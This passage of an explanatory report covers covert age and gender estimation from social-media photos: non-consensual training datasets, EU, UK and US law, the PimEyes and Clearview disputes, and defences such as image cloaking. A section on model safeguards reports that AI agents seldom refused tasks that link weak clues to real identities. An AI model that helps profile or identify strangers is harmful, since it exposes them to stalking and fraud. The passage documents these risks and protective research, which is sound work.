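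Fowler warns of possible harms such as fake profiles and scams aimed at a person's relatives, but he found no sign that anyone misused the pictures. He does not know how long the database was open, whether anyone else found it, or whether ClarityCheck or a contractor managed it, and he does not accuse the company of wrongdoing.

A leak like this would be easy to sort with an age and gender model. At the speeds NIST measured for commercial software, a single processor core could estimate an age for all nine million pictures in three days to four weeks. Anyone who had copied the files could then pick out the ones that seemed to show children or young women and run those through a face search engine to get names. The people in them could not do much about it, because they cannot change their faces the way they could change a leaked password.

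### Where the training photos came from

The photos used to train these models to estimate age and gender also came largely from people who had not been asked for permission. As a result, some people have had their photos both used to train the models and profiled by them.

Levi and Hassner's networks used Adience, a collection of faces from Flickr albums that iPhones had uploaded automatically. Its creators chose these albums because they wanted ordinary snapshots instead of posed portraits. Harvey and LaPlace (2021), who trace the origins of face datasets, counted 10,805 different photos from 168 Flickr accounts. The collection's 26,580 images are faces cropped from those photos, more than two per photo on average.

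If each account belonged to one person, at most 168 of the 2,284 people in the collection (7 percent) could have uploaded their own picture. The others were friends, relatives, children or passers-by whom an account holder had photographed. Emil is in the same position in Lena's beach photo.

The account holders had released the photos under Creative Commons licences, which allow others to reuse them. These licences settle the photographer's copyright, but they do not mean that the people in the photos agreed to anything. Many account holders seem to have changed their minds, because over 9,000 of the photos are now labelled "All Rights Reserved". The new label does not remove the copies that researchers have already downloaded. Harvey and LaPlace found the collection in more than 100 research projects, several of them connected to a defence or commercial organisation.

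IMDB-WIKI, the celebrity dataset used to train DEX, is about 20 times as large as Adience. Rothe and colleagues used software to copy the dates of birth, genders and profile-page pictures of the 100,000 most popular actors on IMDb, then added portraits from Wikipedia, for a total of 523,051 images. Actors who publish photos for work can expect strangers to look at them, but they had less reason to expect that their faces would help software estimate the ages of private people.

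Researchers can ask for consent, but doing so limits how many photos they can collect. Liu and colleagues' 251 volunteers knew the study's purpose and chose their own pictures, and some supplied similar public images instead of personal ones. Tömekçe and colleagues took Reddit users' photos from public archives without asking, for a study meant to warn those users about profiling. They did all the labelling themselves and did not release the labelled photos, which limits the harm.

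People usually cannot find out whether their photos were used to train the strongest models, because Google and OpenAI do not publish lists of their VLMs' training images. A Flickr user can find out whether one of their photos is in the Adience dataset, but anyone else in the photo would first have to know that it exists.

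## What does the law allow?

EU law does not ban estimating a stranger's age or gender from a photo they posted. But anyone who does it outside their private life has to justify copying the photo, usually has to tell the person, and is responsible for what they do with the result. Face recognition faces much stricter rules. The United States has no general federal rule, and the best-known state law probably doesn't cover an estimate that identifies nobody. Authorities in both Europe and the United States have struggled to stop even companies that run huge face search databases.

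### Collecting the photo

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. The UK kept a very similar law after Brexit. Lena's face on her own account is personal data even if she posted the photo publicly, because the definition doesn't depend on who can see the information. The rules apply as soon as someone copies the picture, before any software estimates an age.

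Anyone who copies the photo needs one of the GDPR's six legal grounds for doing so. Consent is one, but it must be specific and informed, so posting a photo publicly does not count as consent to profiling. An investigator who works covertly usually has to rely on "legitimate interests" instead. This requires a genuine purpose for which the photo is necessary, and the interests of the people shown must not outweigh that purpose. Lena could expect strangers to look at a picture she posted, which helps the investigator's case. The case is weaker for Tomas and Emil, who did not post it, and the GDPR gives children's interests particular weight.

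Article 14 applies when someone collects personal data from a source other than the person it describes. The collector must tell that person its identity, what data it holds, where it got the data and why, normally within a month. Exceptions apply if telling the person would take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the purpose of the work. An investigator could argue that telling a suspected fraudster would ruin the investigation. A company that profiles people for advertising would find that harder to argue, since its purpose does not depend on secrecy.

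The EU AI Act also prohibits AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of facial images from the internet or CCTV (Article 5(1)(e), as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Walkow and Pöhn's tool copies pictures from an account that the user has chosen, so its scraping is targeted. A company that copied a million random profile pictures to label them by age would be doing untargeted scraping, but it might not be building a face recognition database, a term the Act does not define. Columbia University's FaceTracer, which let users search faces by description, would have been a borderline case.

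### Does an age estimate count as biometric data?

The GDPR has stricter rules for some biometric data. Article 4(14) defines biometric data as personal data that

- results from specific technical processing,
- relates to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and
- allows or confirms the unique identification of that person.

Recital 51, part of the GDPR's explanatory introduction, adds that a photo counts as biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that allow unique identification or authentication. The template that PimEyes computes from a face meets this test because its purpose is to find the same face elsewhere.

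An age estimate meets the first two conditions but normally not the third. DEX processes a face by technical means and measures physical features, but its output for Lena, 38, fits millions of people. Article 9 bans the processing of especially sensitive data unless an exception applies, but it covers biometric data only when someone processes it "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" a person. An estimator that returns an age and gender and stores nothing else therefore falls outside Article 9.

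Some tools are harder to classify. DeepFace and InsightFace can also recognise faces, and a program that saves their face templates along with the ages holds data that allows identification. Whether Article 9 applies would then depend on what the user intends to do with the templates. A VLM that recognises an actor and gives his known age has also, in effect, identified him, although the user asked only for his age.

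Age and gender are also missing from Article 9's list of sensitive information, which includes race, health, religion and sexual orientation. But in 2022, the EU Court of Justice ruled that Article 9 also protects data that reveals such information indirectly, such as the name of an official's partner. If software labels both spouses in a wedding photo "male", the labels could reveal their sexual orientation.

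An estimate stored beside Lena's name is personal data, even if it is not biometric data. She can ask to see it, have it corrected or object to its use. If a file gives Emil's birth year as 1996 instead of 1998, he is entitled to a correction. The duty to inform him matters because he can use this right only if he knows the file exists.

### The AI Act's rules on biometric categorisation

The AI Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR, with no condition about unique identification. It defines a "biometric categorisation system" as one that assigns people to categories on the basis of such data, and a recital lists age and sex among the possible categories. Under another recital, the Act's concept of biometric data should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR's. This leaves some doubt, but the most natural reading is that age and gender estimators are biometric categorisation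 systems under the AI Act even when their output is not biometric data under the GDPR.

The Act excludes systems that categorise people only because another commercial service strictly requires it. This exclusion might cover a photo filter that has to find a face before adding a hat, but it would not cover a profiling tool that reports age and gender as results in their own right.

Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's race, religion or other beliefs, politics, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. Age and gender are not on this list. Soler and colleagues' profiling tool includes a person's race in its reports. If the tool infers race from the face, the ban could apply to its use in the EU, but the age estimate in the same report would remain legal.

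The Act also has a "high-risk" class of systems, whose developers must manage risks, test accuracy and allow for human oversight. This class includes systems that categorise people by "sensitive or protected" characteristics. It is unclear whether age and gender count as such characteristics. EU law protects people from discrimination on both grounds, which suggests that they do, but the recital on this rule refers only to the characteristics in Article 9 of the GDPR, which don't include age or gender.

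In July 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the amendments did not suspend the bans that already applied. These are the dates for the rules that matter here:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
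| Ban on untargeted scraping for face recognition databases | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on inferring race and the other listed traits | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform people exposed to biometric categorisation | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for biometric systems | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |

The amendments also delayed the duty to mark AI-generated content for systems already on the market. The other transparency duties were not delayed, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's regulator, AKOS. Even after December 2027, the high-risk rules may not cover many existing estimators, because the Act exempts systems that reached the market before the deadline until their design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes how the amendments clarify this grace period.

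The wording of Article 50 makes its duty to inform hard to apply to covert profiling, even though the duty seems well suited to it. The duty protects people "exposed" to the system, who must be told by the time of their first exposure. This makes sense for a shopper standing in front of a camera, but it's less clear that Tomas is exposed when someone in another country runs the system on a photo of him taken 12 years ago. If he is, the person using the software would have to find and tell him before estimating his age.

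The Act exempts open-source systems only if they are not high-risk and do not fall under Article 5 or Article 50. But the Article 50 duty to inform people falls on whoever uses the system, so the developers of a free model such as MiVOLO do not have to inform the people in other users' photos.

### Acting on the result

Using an age estimate to make a decision can be illegal even if producing the estimate was legal. If an employer rejects a job applicant because software estimates his age at 58, EU rules against age discrimination at work apply however the employer obtained the figure. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan.

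The AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age in a way that distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause them significant harm. This could cover software that picks out older people for a pension scam. The Act also bans scoring people over time on their behaviour or inferred characteristics if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context. A landlord who turned down tenants because of a score based partly on their holiday photos might break this rule.

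The July 2026 amendments ban AI systems that make realistic nude or sexual images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 and covers providers whose systems are intended for this or lack reasonable safeguards against it, as well as users who set out to make such images.

### A hobbyist, a newsroom and a data broker

If a hobbyist downloads MiVOLO and runs it on Lena's beach photo out of curiosity, they can probably copy the photo, estimate the three ages and keep the results without telling anyone. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities, and the AI Act exempts people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional way. These exemptions also cover a lot of unpleasant behaviour, including profiling an ex-partner, though criminal law still applies if it amounts to stalking or harassment.

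The exemption ends once the hobbyist publishes the results. The EU Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* (2003) that publishing personal data to an unlimited audience on the internet is not a household activity. The case concerned a Swedish woman who had written about her fellow parish volunteers on a web page. The exemption also doesn't cover companies that supply the tools, so PimEyes still has to follow the GDPR if the hobbyist uploads Tomas's face to its site.

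A newsroom has more freedom to publish. Article 85 of the GDPR requires EU countries to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, and allows them to exempt journalism from many of the rules. The exemptions vary by country. Journalists could often estimate the age of an unknown man in a war video without informing him, especially if the story matters to the public. They would have a weaker case for publishing the estimated age of a bystander.

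Volunteer investigators may also qualify for the press exemption. *Buivids* (2019) concerned a man who filmed police officers in a Latvian police station and put the video on YouTube. The Court of Justice held that he could be acting for journalistic purposes even though he was not a professional journalist, if his only aim was to inform the public. The AI Act has no similar press exemption from its duty to inform people about biometric categorisation, so a newsroom that is exempt from informing people under the GDPR might still have to do so under the AI Act.

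A data broker has the weakest legal position. Suppose a company copies a million public profiles, adds an estimated age and gender to each and sells the list to advertisers. It cannot claim the household or journalism exemption, and its commercial interest will rarely outweigh the interests of people who don't know they are on the list. The company would also have to inform them within a month, or sooner if it sold the data before then. People can object at any time to the use of their data for direct marketing, and the company must then stop using it that way.

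The broker could try to avoid these duties by removing the names and selling only totals, such as the share of women among a brand's followers. Totals that cannot be traced to anyone are not personal data. But the broker would still have processed personal data to calculate them, so it would need a legal ground for copying the photos.

### Police

Police follow a separate EU directive when they investigate crimes. It allows them to process biometric data for identification only where strictly necessary, but doesn't require them to tell a suspect straight away. The AI Act's ban on inferring sensitive traits doesn't cover the categorisation of biometric data in law enforcement, and its duty to inform has an exception for systems that the law permits for detecting or investigating crimes. Police who use an age estimator to sort seized images of child abuse therefore have a much firmer legal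 basis than a volunteer who does the same with Instagram photos.

Germany's cabinet has proposed letting two federal police forces and the migration office use face recognition to search social media, according to Biometric Update's *German govt retries pitch to let police use facial recognition*. More than a dozen civil society groups oppose the plan, partly because they fear that authorities could hire companies such as PimEyes or Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police forces.

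### PimEyes and the German authorities

PimEyes seems to be the sort of service that the scraping ban targets, yet it was still operating in October 2026. Koever reports that when the ban began to apply in February 2025, Germany had no agency to enforce it. The government gave this job to the Bundesnetzagentur, its network regulator, only in the summer of 2026. By October the regulator had received one complaint about PimEyes. It would not comment on planned or current proceedings, so it may be investigating in private. It can start an investigation without a complaint and demand information and documents from the company.

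PimEyes might argue that it built much of its database before February 2025. This would be a poor defence if it still crawls the web for faces, because the ban also covers expanding a database.

Matthias Marx, now a spokesperson for the Chaos Computer Club, had already complained about PimEyes under the GDPR in July 2020, to Hamburg's data protection authority. The authority closed the case in November 2025, and Marx took the authority to court on 30 April 2026. The privacy organisation noyb filed the suit and the Chaos Computer Club supports it, according to *No tolerance for biometric mass surveillance* (kantorkel, 2026) on the club's website.

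noyb's *No action taken against PimEyes* gives more detail. The authority agreed that PimEyes had acted unlawfully and should have answered Marx's request to see and delete his data, but did no more than send the company an "information letter". It gave as its reasons that PimEyes was based in Dubai and did not answer enquiries. During the case, the company had also claimed to be in Poland, the Seychelles and Belize, and noyb says the authority apparently never checked whether these addresses were real.

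This account comes from the people suing the authority, so it may leave out some obstacles. But the authority could have done more than send a letter. noyb suggests freezing the company's money in Europe, ordering its service providers to delete data, or acting against its Georgian director. These measures seem more promising than a fine, which a company with no known office in the EU can ignore. If Marx wins, the authority will have to reconsider his complaint, but PimEyes will not have to close.

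### Clearview AI and the latest UK ruling

Clearview AI, a US company, has faced much more pressure than PimEyes. It copies faces from the public web, turns them into searchable templates and sells access to clients in law enforcement and national security. In 2021, Hamburg's data protection authority ordered it to delete the template of one man, again Matthias Marx, according to Biometric Update's *Delete one person’s biometric records, German Data Protection Authority orders Clearview AI*. The investigation took 11 months, so individual complaints are too slow to empty a database of this size.

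Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Despite these fines, the company's database still held tens of billions of faces when a UK court described it in October 2025.

The UK case shows why it is hard to enforce the law against such companies. In May 2022, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator, fined Clearview £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). Clearview appealed, and in 2023 a lower tribunal ruled that the ICO had no power to act. The Upper Tribunal overturned that ruling on 6 October 2025.

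The GDPR applies to a company with no base in the UK if its processing is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people there. The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025) held that monitoring can consist of automatically collecting, sorting, classifying and storing data for possible later use, with no human watching anyone. It also held that the law covers companies whose processing relates to monitoring by somebody else, such as a client. The ruling rejected Clearview's arguments that its own work was not monitoring and that its clients were foreign state bodies outside the law's reach.

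This reasoning could apply to foreign companies that estimate age and gender. *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR*, a commentary by the law firm Ashfords, explains that the tribunal looked at Clearview's storage of "behaviourally rich" pictures, such as those of people drinking, smoking or attending a sports event. A service that stored British users' holiday photos with an age, a gender and a location would be doing something similar. A service that returned only "27 to 35, male" for a portrait and kept nothing could better argue that it does not monitor behaviour, since age is not a behaviour.

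Clearview then took the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it from 19 to 21 October 2026. According to Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, Clearview loses the appeal if the court finds that the company itself monitors behaviour. Otherwise, the court has to decide whether Clearview's processing relates to its clients' monitoring and, if so, whether the company escapes the law because those clients are foreign states. The charity Privacy International argues that only states can claim this protection, not a private company that works for them.

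Clearview argues that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could put it out of business, according to Burt (2026) in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. Even if Clearview loses, the fine will not become final straight away, because the Upper Tribunal decided only that the regulator had the power to act and sent the rest of Clearview's original appeal back to the lower tribunal.

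### The United States

Collecting public photos is easier in the United States. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court found that copying public web pages probably does not break the main federal anti-hacking law, though a company can still sue someone who breaks its terms of use. The country has no general federal privacy law that would require people to have a reason for copying a photo or to notify the person in it.

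The strongest state law is Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). It covers the collection, possession, disclosure and sale of identifiers such as fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the face or hand, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). Companies need a person's written consent before they collect such a scan. People can sue without waiting for a regulator to act. They can recover at least $1,000 if the company was negligent and at least $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose.

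BIPA excludes photographs, so copying Lena's picture would not break it. Estimating her age might, depending on whether the software creates a scan that can identify her. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states held that BIPA did not cover numerical "face signatures" that could not identify anyone. By that reasoning, an estimator that returns only an age would fall outside the law. But the decision does not bind Illinois courts, and a tool that also stores face templates would carry greater legal risk.

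Recent changes have reduced what companies may owe for violating BIPA. Under the old rule, each scan could count separately, so a company that scanned one person's face in 50 photos might owe $50,000 for negligence. A 2024 amendment lets each person recover damages only once, which would reduce this to $1,000. On 1 April 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, applied the amendment to cases already pending. BIPA also exempts many financial institutions and companies working for state or local government.

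The law has nevertheless changed how Clearview does business. In a settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, the company agreed to a permanent ban on giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with BIPA, as the Seventh Circuit (2026) notes in a later case. It also had to let Illinois residents opt out. The settlement is one reason an ordinary person can search with PimEyes but not Clearview.

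A separate class action has been less successful. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so it offered the people whose faces it had copied a stake that would pay out 23 percent of the company's value if Clearview was sold or went public. Two class members objected, partly because the deal did not stop the scraping (Biometric Update, *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection*). The Seventh Circuit threw out the settlement on 13 July 2026, but only because of procedural flaws. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026), the court found no substantive problem with the stake or with the lack of a ban on scraping. A future settlement could therefore leave the victims with a financial interest in the company's growth.

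Other states offer less protection. Texas requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing face geometry for commercial purposes, but only the state's attorney general can sue. In 2024, Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion to settle one such case over face recognition in users' photos. Washington's 2017 biometric law excludes data generated from photographs, which is what someone profiling people from their social media pictures would have. California lets residents see and delete data that larger companies hold about them, but exempts much publicly available information.

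Federal law mostly applies when someone acts on an estimate. Employers may not reject people aged 40 or over because of their age, or anyone because of their sex. Companies that sell reports for hiring, lending or renting must take reasonable steps to make them accurate and let people dispute errors. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices. None of these rules would stop a curious stranger from estimating someone's age or gender, or a broker from selling age estimates only for advertising.

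### Should the law treat estimation like identification?

The main argument for treating them differently is that an estimator is not meant to identify anyone. The method also works without storing the image, as PPC Land points out. An age and gender estimate narrows a search far less than a face match, and people estimate strangers' ages by eye all the time. Stricter rules could also hinder useful work. For example, researchers who use M3 to correct opinion counts on Twitter could hardly ask every user for explicit consent, even though their results affect no individual.

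This argument is convincing for a shop that estimates a customer's age and deletes the picture, but much less so for OSINT, where the person's name is often on the account. Some of the harm also doesn't depend on identification. A wrong gender label in a trans man's file misrepresents him whether the software recognised his face or someone typed in his username.

Shops could meet an explicit consent requirement by asking at the till and offering an identity check to anyone who refuses. The requirement would mainly burden people who cannot ask, including journalists and researchers as well as stalkers and data brokers, so a blanket rule would restrict some of the most defensible uses along with the worst.

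A better test is whether someone stores the estimate with a name, an account or anything else that identifies a person. The GDPR already works roughly this way, since it covers profiles linked to a person but not anonymous totals. It could go further by requiring anyone who keeps such a profile to mark the age and gender as estimates and record the date of the photo. This would help Emil if a landlord or an employer saw his file, and would not affect the shop or the researcher who publishes only totals.

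Any rule would be hard to enforce against individuals. German authorities have still not stopped PimEyes, even though it has a public website, sells subscriptions and needs a payment provider. Somebody who runs MiVOLO on a laptop needs none of these, and the people in the photos have no way to know it was used on them.

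## What can people, platforms and investigators do to reduce the risk?

Covert profiling takes four steps: collecting a photo, estimating age and gender with software, linking the estimate to a person, and using the result. The most reliable protection is to keep strangers from collecting the photo. Altering a photo before posting it can make estimation or linking harder, but only for some models and often only for a while. Companies can restrict their own services but not the models people have already downloaded, so a lot depends on how investigators behave.

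### Limiting who sees a photo

If Lena makes her account private, a tool that copies public pages cannot collect the beach photo from it. This blocks every later step, whichever model a stranger uses. It does not remove copies that people made while the account was public.

How well a private account protects someone also depends on the people who can still see it. *Privacy Intelligence*, a survey of research on photo sharing (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), gives the example of a woman who shows her holiday photos only to people who know her. An acquaintance can still pass them on, and her partner, who appears in them, may not want her contacts to see him. Tomas and Emil have the same problem, because their own settings don't affect Lena's account.

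Hiding the face gives only limited protection. A sticker over Lena's face would defeat a face search, but MiVOLO could still estimate her age and gender from her body, though less accurately. If her profile picture were a landscape, these models would have no person to analyse, but Yang and colleagues' language model could usually infer gender from the name alone.

### Opt-outs and removal requests

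People can ask PimEyes to leave their face out of its results. This only affects whether searchers can use PimEyes to link photos of them. The photos stay online, and anyone can still run an age estimator on them.

PimEyes's opt-out has not always worked. In 2022, the *New York Times* searched for a woman, with her permission, a month after PimEyes had confirmed that it had removed her results. The search returned more than 100 pictures. The company's owner explained that an opt-out hides only photos that closely resemble the submitted one at the time of the request. People therefore have to repeat it regularly with several pictures, which gives the company more photos of their face.

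PimEyes also sells protection against the exposure it creates. Its cheapest plan includes up to 10 alerts for new pictures, and customers of a more expensive plan can pay extra for an agent who helps with takedowns. The company also explains how to ask website owners and search engines to remove a picture. Even if the bowling club deletes its page about Tomas, he has to ask every other site separately.

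Legal complaints can take even longer, as Matthias Marx found in Hamburg.

### How image cloaking works

Cloaking means changing a photo's pixels slightly so that software misreads the face while people notice little or no difference. The best-known tools, Fawkes (2020) and LowKey (2021), are designed to stop face recognition software from linking photos of the same person, not to prevent age or gender estimation.

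A recognition network g turns a photo x into a template g(x). In its basic form, a cloaking tool looks for a change δ that

maximises distance(g(x + δ), g(x)), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The limit ε keeps the change small, for example at most 16 steps on the usual pixel scale from 0 to 255. The software calculates how each pixel affects the template, shifts all the pixels slightly to move the template away from the original, and repeats this many times. Because the network a face search engine uses is unknown, the software calculates the change using publicly available networks, and the result may also fool others.

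If Lena had posted only cloaked photos, a search engine would hold misleading templates of her. Someone who photographed her on a train and searched for her face would find nothing.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested cloaking tools on photos of 530 celebrities. For one person at a time, they cloaked all the photos that stood in for pictures posted online, then tried to recognise that person in uncloaked pictures. One standard network failed to recognise the person in 55 to 77 percent of the uncloaked pictures, depending on the tool, compared with 8 percent for people who had no cloaked photos.

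### Why published photos lose their protection

Once someone has copied a cloaked photo, they can switch to a better network at any time, while the cloak stays the same. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that an updated version of Fawkes caused a 100 percent error rate on the network it was designed to fool, but failed against MagFace, a network published in March 2021. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP, OpenAI's January 2021 image model, that the researchers had adapted to faces.

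Updating the cloaking tool does not fix photos cloaked with an older version. When half of a person's pictures had the original Fawkes cloak and half had the new one, the network that the new version targeted had an error rate of only 6 percent.

Cloaking tools are public, so the search company can right away cloak photos of other people and train its network to recognise those people despite the cloaking. In the researchers' test, this reduced the error rate for cloaked users to about that of everyone else. A separate detector identified cloaked photos almost perfectly.

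All these results depend on the person cloaking every picture. A single unaltered photo was enough to break the protection, and most adults already have unaltered photos online. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warn that cloaking could reduce privacy if it persuades cautious people to post photos they would otherwise keep offline.

### Cloaks against current software

Newer cloaks often score above 90 percent in their developers' tests, but *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) found that many of these tests are unrealistic. Developers typically shrink the whole photo and pass it to the recognition network, but real systems first find the face, turn it upright and crop it. In one set of photos, this made the face 1.28 times as large as in the usual test, so the network sampled the altered pixels at different points and much of the cloak's effect disappeared.

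The researchers ran the same cloaked photos through both procedures. They tried a standard method, which spreads the changes evenly over the photo, and a method of their own that concentrates them on the face. They also made a version of each that takes the cropping into account. The table shows how often the software failed to match a cloaked photo to the original:

| Cloak | Older networks, usual test | Older networks, realistic test | Newer networks, usual test | Newer networks, realistic test |
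|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55% | 24% | 41% | 2% |
| Standard, adapted to cropping | 68% | 75% | 57% | 47% |
| Face-focused | 93% | 86% | 76% | 35% |
| Face-focused, adapted to cropping | 96% | 98% | 93% | 84% |

Commercial software gave similar results. The standard cloak scored 72 percent protection in the usual test, but protected only 13 percent of photos against Face++.

The best cloak's 84 percent shows that careful design helps a lot. But if Lena posted ten photos, each with an independent 84 percent chance of escaping a match, the chance that all ten would escape would be 0.84¹⁰, or about 17 percent. The 84 percent figure also does not measure protection against networks that do not exist yet.

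Other recent results come from developers' own tests. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) describes FaceCloak, which needs only one photo of a person. FaceCloak generates a few artificial pictures of the person and computes a reusable mask from them. Its average success rate was 85 to 88 percent, but Parlayıcı and colleagues did not include it in their realistic test.

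*Protego* (2025) addresses the case where someone searches with a cloaked photo. If a tool shifts all of Lena's photos in the same direction, they still resemble one another. Without a step to prevent this, searches found 79 percent of a person's protected photos, more than the 72 percent they found without any cloak. With the step, they found 18 percent.

Cloaks also have practical drawbacks. Fawkes needs a lot of computation and works poorly after common image changes, while LowKey can leave visible marks, according to *Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (2026). *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) argues that small pixel changes cannot reliably protect a face and proposes synthesising a new version of the face instead.

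### Hiding age and gender

Semi-adversarial networks alter a photo so that software misjudges a person's gender but can still recognise the face, which is almost the opposite of cloaking. This could suit a company that stores staff photos for door access and wants to stop others from using them to infer personal traits. The method would not protect Lena from a face search.

During training, the network that alters the photo works against a gender classifier and a face matcher. It is rewarded for fooling the classifier and penalised for confusing the matcher, hence "semi-adversarial". Mirjalili, Raschka and Ross (2020), in *PrivacyNet*, extended the method to age and race and let users choose which traits to hide. Their network learns to lower

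loss = realism + 4 × attribute + 4 × matching + 4 × reconstruction

The attribute term is small when a classifier gives the altered face the chosen false label. The matching term is the squared distance between the templates of the original and altered faces. The other two terms are small when the altered picture looks realistic and can be turned back into the original.

PrivacyNet, which alters face photos, raised a commercial gender classifier's error rate to between 20 and 40 percent, and those of two research classifiers to more than 60 percent. Random guessing would be wrong 50 percent of the time, so anyone who knew that a photo had been altered could do better than chance by reversing the research classifiers' answers. Making faces look old produced age errors of about 15 to 20 years, compared with about 5 when the network didn't try to change age. Trying to make faces look middle-aged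 had hardly any effect. Face matching remained almost as accurate as before, but some of the altered photos had visible flaws.

*An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (2021) showed that gender could still be inferred from face templates protected by two systems designed to hide it, and concluded that published results overestimate the protection such systems provide.

Vision-language models need a different approach because they answer in free text. In *Who Can See Through You?*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) adjusted photos until a model tended to refuse private questions but still answered harmless ones. On three older open models, the share of private questions answered fell from 77–94 percent to 14–25 percent.

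It is harder to protect a photo against a model that the tool's developers cannot inspect. PrivMark, a tool described by Xing, Akbari and colleagues (2026), in *PrivMark*, changes a photo so that a model's internal values resemble those behind a neutral description or a refusal. On the models it was designed for, it reduced mentions of age, gender, race, eye colour and weight by 60 to 86 percent. The effect on commercial models was much smaller:

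| Model describing the photo | Reduction with random noise | Reduction with PrivMark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21% | 24–35% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 20–26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1% | 6% |

The ranges cover versions of PrivMark designed for two open models. Even against Claude, meaningless noise would have caused some of the reduction. The alterations also lowered the open models' accuracy on unrelated questions from 61–63 percent to 46–50 percent. Xing and colleagues say nobody should present PrivMark to users as a guarantee.

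Age estimators are nevertheless easy to fool with pixel changes tailored to a specific model. Imgrund and colleagues reliably misled every model they studied with changes of less than one step on the 0 to 255 scale of pixel values. Lena can't use this as a practical defence, because she can't know which model a stranger will use.

### What platforms and model makers can do

Platforms can make large-scale collection harder by limiting how many profiles each account can view. If a site allowed 500 a day, a data broker who wanted a million profiles would need 2,000 accounts for a day, or one account for more than five years. The limit would not affect a stalker who wants one profile, or Walkow and Pöhn's demonstration, which collected 19 pictures. A site could also show only small versions of photos to logged-out visitors, which would make estimation and recognition less accurate.

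Model makers can remove the outputs, as Microsoft did with its age and gender estimates. They can also train a VLM to refuse questions about people's traits, but current refusals vary widely between models and protect some ethnic groups more than others. *VISTA* (2026) measured how often six models declined to answer questions about people in photos. GPT-4o-mini refused less than 2 percent of the time, while Phi-3.5-Vision refused 49 to 65 percent of the time, depending on the person's ethnic group. Qwen2-VL refused for 51 percent of Asian people but only 35 percent of Black people.

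Tömekçe and colleagues found that the wording of a request also affects whether GPT-4V answers. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) reports that GPT sometimes answers and sometimes refuses the same request.

Refusals offer even less protection when the task is to link clues to a person. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) tested AI agents, which carry out several steps on their own. None refused when the task looked like ordinary analysis. When the request was explicit, Claude 4.5 still almost never refused, and GPT-5's highest refusal rate was 25 percent. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MultiPriv*, tested more than 50 VLMs on invented people and found that the models' safeguards also varied by language and the kind of private information.

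Stricter refusals would have costs as well, for example for blind people who want a description of who is in a family photo.

All of these measures are less effective when people can download a model's weights. An online provider can notice a customer who submits 50,000 faces, close the account or quickly change the model. It has no such control over a copy of MiVOLO running on a laptop. MiVOLO can't refuse requests and returns an age for any picture. Some downloadable VLMs do refuse, but a user can switch to one that refuses less often. In Xing and colleagues' test, LLaVA-1.5 refused only 3 percent of direct questions about personal traits, compared with 54 percent for InternVL3.

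Developers of free models still control the default settings. They could set the software to return an age range instead of a single age, warn when a face is too small for a reliable estimate, and leave gender estimation off. These defaults would prevent mistakes by people who don't change the settings, but they would not stop a determined stalker.

### Rules for investigators

The *Berkeley Protocol*, which is guidance and not law, advises investigators to collect and process information only if they can state a purpose, the information is necessary for that purpose, and the amount is proportionate to it.

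Suppose a journalist wants to know whether Tomas is the director of a company she is investigating. She has a clear purpose, and the company register gives the director's date of birth. An age estimate from the beach photo could show that Tomas is far too young or too old to be the director. She does not need Lena's or Emil's age, so she should crop them out before running the software. Estimating the ages of all 800 of Lena's contacts in case one is interesting would be disproportionate.

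An investigator who writes down their own impression before looking at the software's estimate has a second opinion that the estimate hasn't influenced. They should also check that the software cropped the right face and, if possible, run it on several photos of the person.

Rules for face recognition provide a sensible minimum standard for using age estimates. Bellingcat does not treat a PimEyes match as proof of identity. After wrongly arresting Robert Williams, Detroit's police agreed in a 2024 settlement not to arrest anyone based on a face recognition match alone. An age estimate is much weaker evidence than a face match, so it should never be the only reason to name, accuse or arrest someone.

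### Reporting an estimate

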